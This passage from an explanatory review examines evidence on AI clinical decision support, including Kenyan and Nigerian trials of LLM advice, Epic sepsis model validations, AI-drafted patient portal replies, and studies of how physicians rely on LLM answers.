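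A bigger concern is that the panel could judge care only from clinicians' notes. AI Consult encourages fuller notes, and by the end of the study the typical note had about 600 characters in the AI group and 490 in the other. A clinician who gave the same care but described it better could have received a higher rating.

The software made little difference until Penda pushed clinicians to use it. At first, both groups finished 35–40% of visits with a red alert unresolved, even though only one group could see the alerts. Penda then coached its staff and showed clinicians how they ranked against their colleagues. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other. Visits in the AI group were longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 in the other group.

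Eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they did not feel better. The difference could be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Penda's safety reports from the study period included two deaths. One was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician could not see the tool's alerts, which had recommended closer checks of the heart and lungs. The other was a baby in the AI group with low oxygen. Red alerts had recommended oxygen, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

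OpenAI, which sells the model, funded the study, chose the physician raters, and took part in the analysis and writing. Most of the other authors worked for Penda.

### The randomized trial

A second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026), followed what happened to patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and Kenyan and British researchers ran it with PATH, a global health nonprofit. It was more independent than the first study, but two of its authors hold stock options in Penda. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the trial.

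Between April and July 2025, the trial enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to use AI Consult, which used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and 51 to work without it. Research assistants phoned patients after 3 and 14 days without knowing each patient's group. The main outcome was treatment failure, which meant that within 14 days the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death.

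Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77). The 95% confidence interval ranged from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase (0.55 to 1.08), so the trial did not show that patients fared better with AI.

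### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

The raw figures slightly favour the control group, but the adjusted figures favour AI. This can happen because the researchers randomized officers rather than patients, and some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 in the AI group and 585 in the control group.

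If treatment fails more often at clinics like Zimmerman, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the AI group will have a worse total for reasons unrelated to AI. This example with invented numbers shows the effect:

| Treatment failures | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 1 of 100 (1%) | 9 of 600 (1.5%) |
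| Both clinics together | 31 of 1,100 (2.8%) | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) |

AI does better at each clinic but worse when the clinics are combined. The adjustment corrects for this mainly by comparing patients within the same clinic, so the adjusted figure is fairer. Agweyu and colleagues published the number of patients at each clinic but not the number of failures, so readers can't check how much of the reversal comes from this imbalance.

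WEMU reported the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That figure is the adjusted estimate, and the actual number of failures was slightly higher with AI. The estimates also favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but these are not 14 independent pieces of evidence, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

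### Better notes without better outcomes

The trial did find better records. Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating with AI were 74% higher for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan. These improvements might not be visible in patients' health two weeks later, for several reasons.

Most of these patients would have recovered anyway. About 60% had a fever or an infection, and treatment failed for only 2% of the control group. The researchers had planned a trial large enough to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which would have been a very large effect for a tool that comments on notes. Bilal Mateen, one of the authors, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

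Fourteen days is also too short to show some benefits, since a patient whose high blood pressure goes unnoticed may feel fine for years. However, clinicians with AI didn't record more new diagnoses of high blood pressure either (4.7% of adults, compared with 5.5% in the control group). Among patients with a high fever, 76% received antibiotics with AI and 79% without. Both differences could be due to chance. If treatment had improved as much as the ratings suggest, some of these figures should probably have changed, so part of the improvement may have been in what clinicians wrote rather than in how they treated patients.

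Patients' behaviour can also make good care look bad. In the OpenAI study, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate medicines. Korom and colleagues think patients were reacting to whether they got the medicine they wanted. If an officer rightly refuses an antibiotic, the patient may come back dissatisfied and still coughing, and that visit could count as a treatment failure.

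Finally, many officers in the control group had probably already learned something from an earlier version of AI Consult, which Penda had offered its staff in 2024. They also worked alongside colleagues who still had the tool. Both kinds of exposure would make the two groups more alike.

The trial found one small saving: spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient with AI. Running the model cost $0.04 per patient, excluding the cost of building and maintaining the software.

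Trials like this are still rare. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that covered 4,609 studies of medical LLMs up to late 2025 and found only 19 prospective randomized trials with real-world data. Several of the paper's authors work at the AI company Atman Labs.

### A thousand red alerts

The trial's expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of cases, mostly so in 42.4%, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, and the panel judged 71.6% of their decisions unjustified.

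This looks like severe under-reliance, but a breakdown of the panel's judgements makes it less clear:

| What the officer did | Alerts | Panel judged it justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |

The panel almost always approved when an officer did everything the software had advised, and rarely approved otherwise. Most of the decisions it judged unjustified came from officers who had followed part of the advice. But the panel rated 424 pieces of advice as only "mostly" safe and appropriate, and officers may have been right not to follow some of those in full.

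The panel also worked from records, whereas an officer could see the patient, might know that the patient could not pay for another test, and may have done things without typing them. Officers ignored 214 alerts entirely, about one red alert in five, without good reason in the panel's view. Those alerts are firmer evidence of under-reliance.

An earlier study of AI Consult found that officers also made the opposite mistake. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. At that time the tool, also based on GPT-4o, gave advice only when the clinician clicked a button. Several of the authors work at Penda.

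Physician reviewers found that 99% of the responses agreed with local guidelines, but that 115 (7.8%) contained potentially harmful advice. Some errors came from missing local context. The model read "FGC", which Kenyan clinicians use for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, which is normal at Nairobi's altitude. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the advice.

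Clinicians fully or partly adopted 67 of the 115 harmful responses (58%). In 547 visits, the clinician's first note contained a safety problem, and the AI's advice led to a full or partial correction in 118 of them (22%). Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice.

The comparison is not quite fair, though. When the researchers re-examined the responses that reviewers had marked as major safety concerns, they found that in most of them the AI had left something out or endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's note. Clinicians could "adopt" such advice just by leaving the plan alone, but they had to change the plan to adopt helpful advice.

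### More tests or fewer?

LLMs tend to recommend more care than doctors do, at least on written cases. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared how LLMs and physicians decided whether a patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed tests or referrals. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. MedGemma-27B and DeepSeek-R1-32B did worse than the other models even on the basic cases.

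Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested this with real patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers with a three-year diploma saw 660 patients and wrote a plan for each. An LLM commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it. A physician then independently examined each patient and provided the actual treatment, so the AI's advice did not affect their care. One author works for EHA Clinics, which runs both sites.

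The researchers also offered laboratory tests for three common conditions to patients with matching symptoms, so they could check whether the AI had led health workers to test the right people.

| Share of patients | Malaria | Urinary infection | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health worker ordered a test, before AI advice | 54.4% | 7.6% | 9.1% |
| Health worker ordered a test, after AI advice | 50.4% | 11.6% | 14.5% |
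| Physician ordered a test | 24.0% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Patient had symptoms and an abnormal test | 2.6% | 4.2% | 10.9% |

The AI's advice reduced malaria testing, which was far too common for the dry season, and led to 27 more anaemia tests and 15 more urine tests. Each group of extra tests found one case. Health workers' plans would have missed anaemia in about 10% of patients, and the advice hardly changed this. The physicians missed about as many cases.

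A few extra urine tests may be worth doing at about 50 cents each, but the model was poor at choosing whom to test, even though its instructions were meant to prevent excessive testing. Health workers could also misapply good advice. In one case, the model recommended confirming malaria with a positive test before starting treatment, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the malaria drug. The patient did have malaria, so the drug would have been right, but only by luck.

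The results on testing at Penda are also weak. Korom and colleagues found 10% fewer errors in test ordering with AI Consult, counting both missing and unnecessary tests. When they accounted for differences between clinicians and clinics, the effect was about the same size but no longer statistically significant.

The colour of the alerts about tests did not show which visits were more likely to have testing errors. Physicians found such errors in 29% of visits where the last alert about tests was red, 33% where it was yellow and 31% where it was green. Colour was more informative for diagnosis, where they found errors in 46% of visits with a red last alert, 35% with a yellow one and 21% with a green one. GPT-4o could apparently recognise a doubtful diagnosis much better than a doubtful test order.

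### How good is the advice?

In Nigeria, three academic doctors read the notes of 59 patients and found that the share of plans with errors was 16 percentage points lower for the AI-assisted plans than for the original ones. The physicians who had examined the same patients saw no clear improvement. The patients were chosen mostly because the physicians had seen large errors or large changes in their plans.

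The difference seemed to come mainly from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic doctors rated the AI's advice on it more highly, perhaps because they knew more about the long-term risks. The physicians on site may have thought that a patient who had come about something else was unlikely to keep taking blood pressure tablets. Abaluck and colleagues can't tell which group was right. The disagreement is a reason to be cautious about the ratings at Penda, which came from physicians who had only read the notes.

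Across the study, the model suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. The researchers used a second model, GPT-5, to compare these suggestions with the physicians' own plans. About 53% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest were unclear. Health workers followed about a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those they followed brought the plan closer, only slightly better than if they had picked suggestions at random. Yet in 95% of visits, they reported that the AI had helped them provide better care.

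Even the best of 31 LLMs made severe errors when researchers from Stanford and Harvard tested them on 100 real primary care consultation cases, according to PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors*. The best models made 12 to 15 severe errors per 100 cases, and the worst made more than 40. The best models still scored higher on safety than generalist physicians did.

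About three quarters of the errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test the patient needed. An omitted test doesn't appear among the queued orders that a clinician approves.

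## How does AI flag risks and help with work after the visit?

A risk flag can draw attention to a test or diagnosis that nobody has thought of. After the visit, AI also drafts replies to patients, comments on test results and checks finished notes. Most flags are false alarms, so clinicians may stop reading them. But they may send drafts without checking them, because most read well.

### From score to flag

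Joan's kidney flag reached her doctor's inbox because a predictive model scored her above the clinic's threshold. The choice of threshold can affect the doctor's workload as much as the model's quality does.

Two figures describe how a model performs at a given threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the software flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it leaves alone. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients for a condition that 2% of them have, and the model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%:

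| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who really have the condition. Here it is 16 out of 114, or 14%, so about six flags in seven are false. The value is this low despite the 80% and 90% figures because there are 49 times as many patients without the condition as with it, so even a 10% error rate among them produces far more false flags than true ones.

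The same model's flags would be correct much more often in a specialist clinic where 20% of patients had the condition. It would produce 160 true flags and 80 false ones, a positive predictive value of 67%.

The family clinic could also raise its threshold. If that cut sensitivity to 50% and raised specificity to 97%, flags would fall from 114 to about 39, and a quarter of them would be right. But the software would miss ten patients with the condition instead of four.

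Alert fatigue is the tendency to dismiss alerts after seeing too many that were false or unhelpful. It is partly a sensible response when most alerts are false. If each of the 114 flags takes five minutes to check, the clinic spends nine and a half hours finding 16 patients. A doctor who closes every flag unread will be right 86% of the time. Joan's doctor had closed a dozen other flags that week, and at these rates one or two of them would have been real.

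Hospitals see results close to this example. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran Epic's newer sepsis model silently during 198,494 visits to Boston-area hospitals. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and 2.9% of the patients had it. At a threshold that balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model caught 82% of cases and wrongly flagged 19% of the other patients. Of the patients it flagged, 11% had sepsis (its positive predictive value).

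### What became of the Epic sepsis model

Epic's sepsis models have had unusually thorough outside testing. The company released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. It raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed 67% of sepsis cases, and its positive predictive value was 12%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

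The Michigan team also reported an AUROC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model caught about 33% of cases, not the 63% that news reports sometimes infer from the AUROC.

Part of the problem was that Epic had trained the model to identify sepsis at the point when clinicians recognised it, as the researchers explained in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so a score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection, when an alert was of little use.

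Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits at four US health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92. With the threshold set at each site to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. The 2021 results are therefore a poor guide to the current model, but they still matter for many hospitals because more than 100 organisations were using the first version in August 2025, while 95 were using the second.

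The newer model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, so one patient can still set off many alerts. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. A hospital can suppress repeat alerts for eight hours after the first, which greatly reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

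Epic's pediatric sepsis model identified only 36% of the 189 sepsis cases in a test on 166,943 emergency visits in New York, according to TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases*. Only 3% of the visits it flagged involved sepsis. Because sepsis occurred in about one visit in 900, even a good model would raise mostly false alarms. The missed cases are harder to excuse, especially among Black children, for whom the model identified only 22% of cases.

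Better accuracy helps patients only if somebody responds to the flag. RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey sent alerts from another Epic model, the Deterioration Index, directly to rapid response teams, which see hospital patients who are getting worse. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%* reports that these teams attended 37.5% of high-risk patients' stays, up from 25.3%, and that deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The figures compare periods before and after the rollout, so other changes at the 11 hospitals may have contributed. Family doctors who receive alerts in their inboxes don't have a similar team to respond to them.

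### Flags in the clinic

Some outpatient flags check a patient's record against a rule and don't predict anything. Software can find overdue screening by comparing the date of a patient's last mammogram with the recommended interval. This fails when the patient had the test elsewhere and the record doesn't show it. A correct flag may also not be worth acting on, for example if the patient is dying of another disease.

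Missed follow-up is harder to detect, because the software has to determine what should have happened after an abnormal result and then check whether it did. A repeat kidney test may be recorded as a coded result in the EHR or mentioned only in a specialist's letter, or the patient may have booked an appointment for it but not attended.

Incidental findings are things a radiologist notices while looking for something else, such as a small lump in the lung on a scan for chest pain. The advice to scan again in six months is often a sentence near the end of a report, so the software has to interpret the text to find it. It also has to detect when a later scan has already made that follow-up unnecessary.

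TechTarget's *Athenahealth dials in on value-based care with AI-native capabilities* describes a tool from athenahealth, a company that sells an EHR to outpatient practices. The tool finds patients who have missed a preventive screening or a check-up for a chronic disease and prepares a message inviting each of them in, which the practice has to review before it goes out. The reviewer can easily see whether the message is polite, but has to open the chart to see whether the patient needs the test.

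There is much less outside evidence on these flags than on sepsis alerts. The closest is on Epic's readmission model, which predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly after going home. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined five studies with 145,595 patients and found an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.73 in Epic's own test. This gap is smaller than the sepsis model's, but the result doesn't show that flagged patients received better follow-up.

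### Diagnoses inferred from the chart

Another athenahealth tool flags conditions that a patient seems to have but that nobody has recorded as a diagnosis. For instance, a chart might contain several high blood sugar results but no mention of diabetes. The company first announced these "clinically inferred diagnoses" in September 2025, and the feature TechTarget described was still in beta a year later.

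The feature also affects payment. Under many US contracts, an insurer or Medicare (the public programme for older people) pays a fixed amount per patient, adjusted for how ill the patient is. The adjustment depends on recorded diagnoses, which Medicare sorts into groups called Hierarchical Condition Categories (HCCs). Adding a diagnosis from one of these groups can raise the payment even if the patient's treatment stays the same.

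The company is open about this use. TechTarget reports that the feature supports care planning and "appropriate" HCC capture. In an earlier announcement, athenahealth said its software's inferences help make documentation complete, compliant and "supportive of the billing process".

Missing diagnoses deserve attention because they can affect both payment and care. If payment did not account for illness, practices would lose money on their sickest patients and have a reason to avoid them. A practice that treats diabetes without recording it has the same problem on a smaller scale. Many drug warnings and screening reminders also depend on recorded diagnoses.

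Critics of this payment system object that it rewards recording a disease, whether or not anyone treats it. A practice can gain from a correct diagnosis that changes nothing for the patient, and from a doubtful one that a busy doctor accepts. The incentive also favors adding diagnoses over removing them. TechTarget describes the feature as searching for diagnoses missing from the record. Software that also searched for recorded diagnoses the patient doesn't have would sometimes reduce payments.

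Both arguments apply to Joan. Suppose the software could read the scanned letter, and it flagged severe chronic kidney disease because of her eGFR of 28. If the doctor opened the letter to check, he would also find the naproxen, and the flag might save her kidneys. But a kidney problem must last at least three months to count as chronic, and naproxen may have lowered her result temporarily, so he should review her medicines and repeat the test. If he just clicked "accept", he would record a more serious diagnosis, which usually pays more, and leave her on the same drugs.

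A practice could find out which of these happens more often by counting how many accepted diagnoses a later test confirmed, how many led to a change in treatment, and how many old diagnoses the software helped to remove. TechTarget reports no such figures from athenahealth. They would be worth having before a wide release, since athenahealth (2026) reports that its AI features in general were available to 170,000 clinicians by August 2026.

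### Twenty doctors and four flawed drafts

Patients send their doctors many portal messages, and the EHR can now draft replies. In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors check these drafts. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how they asked 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area to answer 18 patient messages, each with an AI draft.

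Four of the drafts had serious flaws. One misspelled a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses when a child had signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each flaw, and only one caught all four. On average, each physician missed two-thirds of the flaws. Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each flawed draft unedited, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. So at least four others edited each draft but left the mistake in.

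Afterwards, 75% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were safe to use, and 90% agreed that they were trustworthy. Most of the drafts were fine, so these opinions had some basis, but they show that a survey of satisfied users can miss a serious safety problem.

We can't tell from the simulation how often this happens in practice. The patients were fictitious, and a physician might have been more careful with a child she knew, or less careful at the end of a long day with nobody watching. The researchers also chose how many drafts would be flawed. And 20 physicians is a small group: if 13 of them miss an error, the true rate among similar physicians could plausibly be from about 40% to 85%.

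The study also had no group that answered the same messages without AI, so it shows that physicians are unreliable at catching errors in drafts but doesn't show how many errors the drafts caused.

### What clinicians do with real drafts

In daily work, clinicians can and often do ignore AI drafts. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch university hospital who could start each reply from a draft or a blank page. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used EHR logs to track 75 health professionals in New York. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, compared AI drafts at Stanford with the replies clinicians sent.

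| Study | Period | Use of drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues | March–June 2024 | 58% of 919 replies started from the draft, and 25% kept more than a tenth of its text |
| *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* | October 2023–August 2024 | 19.4% |
| Chen and colleagues | October 2024–January 2025 | 132 of 1,570 drafts (8%) |

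The Dutch usage figures depend heavily on the definition of "use". Clinicians chose the draft for 529 replies but replaced nearly all of it in 302 of them. In the other 227, the typical reply kept most of the draft's words. The table doesn't give the percentage of drafts that clinicians sent unchanged, which would be the closest match to the simulation's 35% to 45%. An earlier tool at Ohio State was also unpopular. Lee (2025), in *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, reports that after months of adjustments to the tool's instructions, two of the six volunteer physicians had dropped out and the other four voted against adopting it.

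Clinicians seem to reject many of the worst drafts. Chen and colleagues had an LLM check all 1,570 drafts for errors, and it found 0.27 errors per draft in those clinicians used and 0.69 in those they discarded. Obvious faults, such as greeting the patient by the wrong name or leaving a question unanswered, were much rarer in the drafts clinicians used. Some subtle omissions, including failing to tell a patient to seek urgent care, were slightly more common in those drafts.

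This fits the simulation, where most physicians missed the blood clot and the sick child. But the Stanford evidence on this point is weak, because missed urgent care increased by 1.1 percentage points, which is only one or two drafts in a group of 132. The AI checker was also unreliable. When a physician reviewed 100 of the drafts, the checker's list of errors matched the physician's in only half.

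The physician found at least one error in 57 of those 100 drafts. The researchers had chosen half the sample from drafts that the software had flagged, so this figure isn't an estimate of how often drafts are wrong.

Drafts haven't saved much time so far. In the Dutch study, clinicians who kept a good part of the draft wrote faster (74 seconds, against 88 for a blank reply) but took longer to start (53 seconds against 34), so their total times were almost the same. Their messages were also longer, at 54 words against 34.

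In New York, replies that used an AI draft went out about 7% sooner. But the software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. Reading both the draft and the patient's message took more than twice as long as reading the message alone, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*.

These tools used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer systems can write better drafts. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated replies to 51 messages from cancer patients. They preferred drafts from two systems run by the hospital to Epic's and thought the hospital systems' drafts would need less editing. Those systems did best on completeness and empathy. The differences in correctness were smaller, so the drafts clinicians preferred may not be much safer.

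### The Dartmouth conversations

In a much larger Dartmouth study, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) examined how much editing AI drafts would need. They collected 146,000 patient messages from a rural health system, along with the replies that clinicians had sent. Clinicians had written these replies themselves, although the university's press release, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, describes a portal that uses AI to draft replies. The researchers used about 144,000 of the conversations to train models and tested AI-drafted replies to about 700 messages, without sending any of the drafts to patients.

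To estimate how much editing the AI drafts would need, software split each clinician's reply into sentences and looked for the same content in the draft. It then measured how much of the reply the draft contained and how much of the draft the clinician would have to delete. Drafts from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the large commercial models, contained 43% of the content in clinicians' replies, but clinicians would keep only 20% of the drafts' text. From these two measures, the researchers estimate that the best models would reduce editing by 25% to 26%.

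That result looks better when compared with human drafts. For 40 of the messages, several clinicians wrote replies independently, and using one clinician's reply as a draft for another would have reduced editing by only 24%. Clinicians evidently disagree a lot about what to write, so a large number of edits doesn't mean that the draft was wrong. And as the simulation showed, an edited draft can still contain its original error. Hospitals that monitor only how much clinicians edit will therefore learn more about clinicians' writing preferences than about whether the drafts are safe.

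Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and about medicines in 30%, while three small models without special training did so in 2% and 5%. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of replies, compared with 34% for clinicians. The exact gap is uncertain because some of the clinicians were writing example answers for the study, with a list of topics to consider.

Dartmouth gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and was worried about constant nausea. The AI drafted a reply saying the medicine might require some changes to her diet. A physician deleted this and asked whether she could be pregnant. The AI's advice was plausible enough that a hurried reader could have approved it, but it came too early, before anyone had ruled out pregnancy.

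Training can reduce this problem. After Seegmiller and colleagues trained the small models on examples that rewarded the right kinds of content, 29% of the models' replies included questions about symptoms and 20% included questions about medicines. Asking Joan what her "new tablets" were would have helped her more than a well-written explanation of her new metformin dose.

### Comments on test results

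When a test result arrives, an LLM can draft a short explanation for the patient, as Epic's Art does at Memorial Hermann. No trial of these explanations alone appears to be public, so the evidence has to come from studies of messages in general.

Limited access to older results is one likely difficulty. When a patient at Ohio State wrote about a test result, the tool that Lee studied had access to results from the previous 2,922 hours, or about four months. For general messages, it had access to no results. The fall in Joan's eGFR from 49 to 28 over fourteen months matters at least as much as the latest value, but with a four-month limit, a comment could call the 28 low but couldn't mention the fall.

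Lee and another physician reviewed 201 of the tool's drafts, on results and other subjects. They found problems with the information in 44% of the drafts and good, clearly delivered information in only 21%. The drafts often didn't tell patients what they wanted to know. The tool ran on GPT-3.5, which is now very old. A current model would probably explain a blood test much better, but it would still need the earlier result.

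The models' readiness to offer medical assessments is also a concern because Seegmiller and colleagues counted explanations of test results as assessments. A reassuring comment such as "your iron levels look normal" may be accurate but still wrong for the patient. Someone with heavy bleeding may need more tests even if her iron is still in the normal range, and she may stop asking if her doctor appears to have told her that everything is fine.

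### Checking visits that are over

AI can also review a visit after the patient has gone home and look for a diagnosis the clinician missed. Because the clinician has already made a first judgement, the software can't influence it, which is an advantage over advice during the visit.

The closest evidence comes from a randomized trial in two US emergency departments, published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2026. An LLM read the records of patients with sepsis, checked whether staff had completed the steps in a national quality measure, and quickly sent the results to the physicians. Physicians completed the required care for 82.9% of patients in the AI group and 70.1% in the control group, according to Clairyon (2026), which makes the software. The company also says the AI agreed with expert reviewers 92% of the time.

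Quick feedback apparently changed what physicians did, which most studies of flags can't show. But the trial measured whether staff followed a checklist for a known disease, not whether AI can find diseases that everyone has overlooked. Clairyon reports no effect on survival. There seems to be no published trial of AI review for missed diagnoses in outpatient clinics.

The same calculation applies to such a review. If clinicians missed an important diagnosis in 2% of visits, and the software was as accurate as the model in the 1,000-patient example, about six in seven of the charts it flagged would be false alarms. Each one could lead to a worrying phone call and another blood test. A clinic could reduce this burden by having a nurse or a second doctor screen the flags, but somebody would have to pay for that time.

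Software that compared Joan's new prescription with the scanned letter could have caught the metformin error that evening, perhaps before she took the first larger dose. It would have found nothing wrong if it had checked only the signed note.

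## How often do clinicians follow AI advice that is wrong?

Clinicians often agree with AI advice, but agreement alone doesn't show that they relied on it. PreA's copying test had this weakness. To detect over-reliance, researchers have to know whether the advice was wrong and what the clinician would have decided without it. They can ask for the clinician's answer before showing the AI's, or compare clinicians who got wrong advice with similar clinicians who got none.

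### How to measure reliance

Suppose a doctor answers a question, sees the AI's answer and may then change her own. Two rates describe how well she uses the advice. The correction rate is the share of her wrong answers that she corrects when the AI is right. The retention rate is the share of her right answers that she keeps when the AI is wrong.

A doctor who always follows the AI has a correction rate of 100% and a retention rate of 0%. A doctor who always ignores it has a correction rate of 0% and a retention rate of 100%. An ideal doctor would score 100% on both. A low correction rate means under-reliance, and a low retention rate means over-reliance.

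The effect on accuracy also depends on how many answers change in each direction:

Net change in accuracy = (wrong answers corrected − right answers spoiled) ÷ all decisions

The same doctor can become more accurate with one AI and less accurate with another. Suppose she switches to the AI's answer 65% of the time when only the AI is right, and keeps her own answer 65% of the time when only she is right. If only the AI is right on 20 of 100 questions and only she is right on 5, she corrects 13 answers and spoils about 2, a gain of about 11 percentage points. With a worse AI, those numbers might be 5 and 20. She would then correct about 3 answers and spoil 7, a loss of about 4 points, even though she treated the advice in the same way. A rise in accuracy therefore doesn't show that clinicians are good at catching the AI's errors, because the AI may have made few.

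### The CORA study

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both rates with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Their software, CORA, searches treatment guidelines and a dermatology textbook, uses an LLM to answer, and shows the passages it used. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first chose an answer unaided, then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could revise their own. The researchers had not told them in the invitation that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

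Over 736 decisions, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, a net gain of 87 correct answers, or 11.8 percentage points. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, 8 stayed the same and one got worse.

The published counts also make it possible to sort the decisions by who was right at the start:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right at the end |
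|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

The correction rate was 64% (second row). The retention rate was 65% (third row), so when CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician switched to a wrong answer about a third of the time.

The study had no group that reconsidered each question without CORA's advice, so some of the improvement could have come from thinking again. The last row suggests that thinking again didn't help much, because physicians corrected none of the 44 wrong answers where CORA was also wrong. Those questions may have been unusually hard, though. In the first row, physicians changed six right answers to wrong ones even though CORA's advice was also right, so only 17 of the 23 changes from right to wrong followed wrong advice.

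CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%). Physicians would have scored higher if they had always followed its advice. They got 61 answers wrong by rejecting good advice and 17 by accepting bad advice, so under-reliance caused more errors than over-reliance in this study.

When CORA was right, physicians' accuracy rose by 16 percentage points, and when it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 18. If physicians had kept treating its answers in the same way, CORA could have been wrong much more often, on nearly half the questions, and still have improved their accuracy on average. This calculation counts every error equally, but in a clinic a missed melanoma matters more than a poor choice of acne cream.

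### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Physicians treated CORA's answers very differently depending on whether they thought the sources backed them up:

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected a wrong answer when CORA was right | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept a right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

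Physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a source looked convincing, but almost never when the sources looked unconvincing. Chanda and colleagues think physicians often failed to notice when a passage covered the right disease and drug but lacked the fact needed to answer the question. In half of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, the physician judged that at least one source supported CORA's answer.

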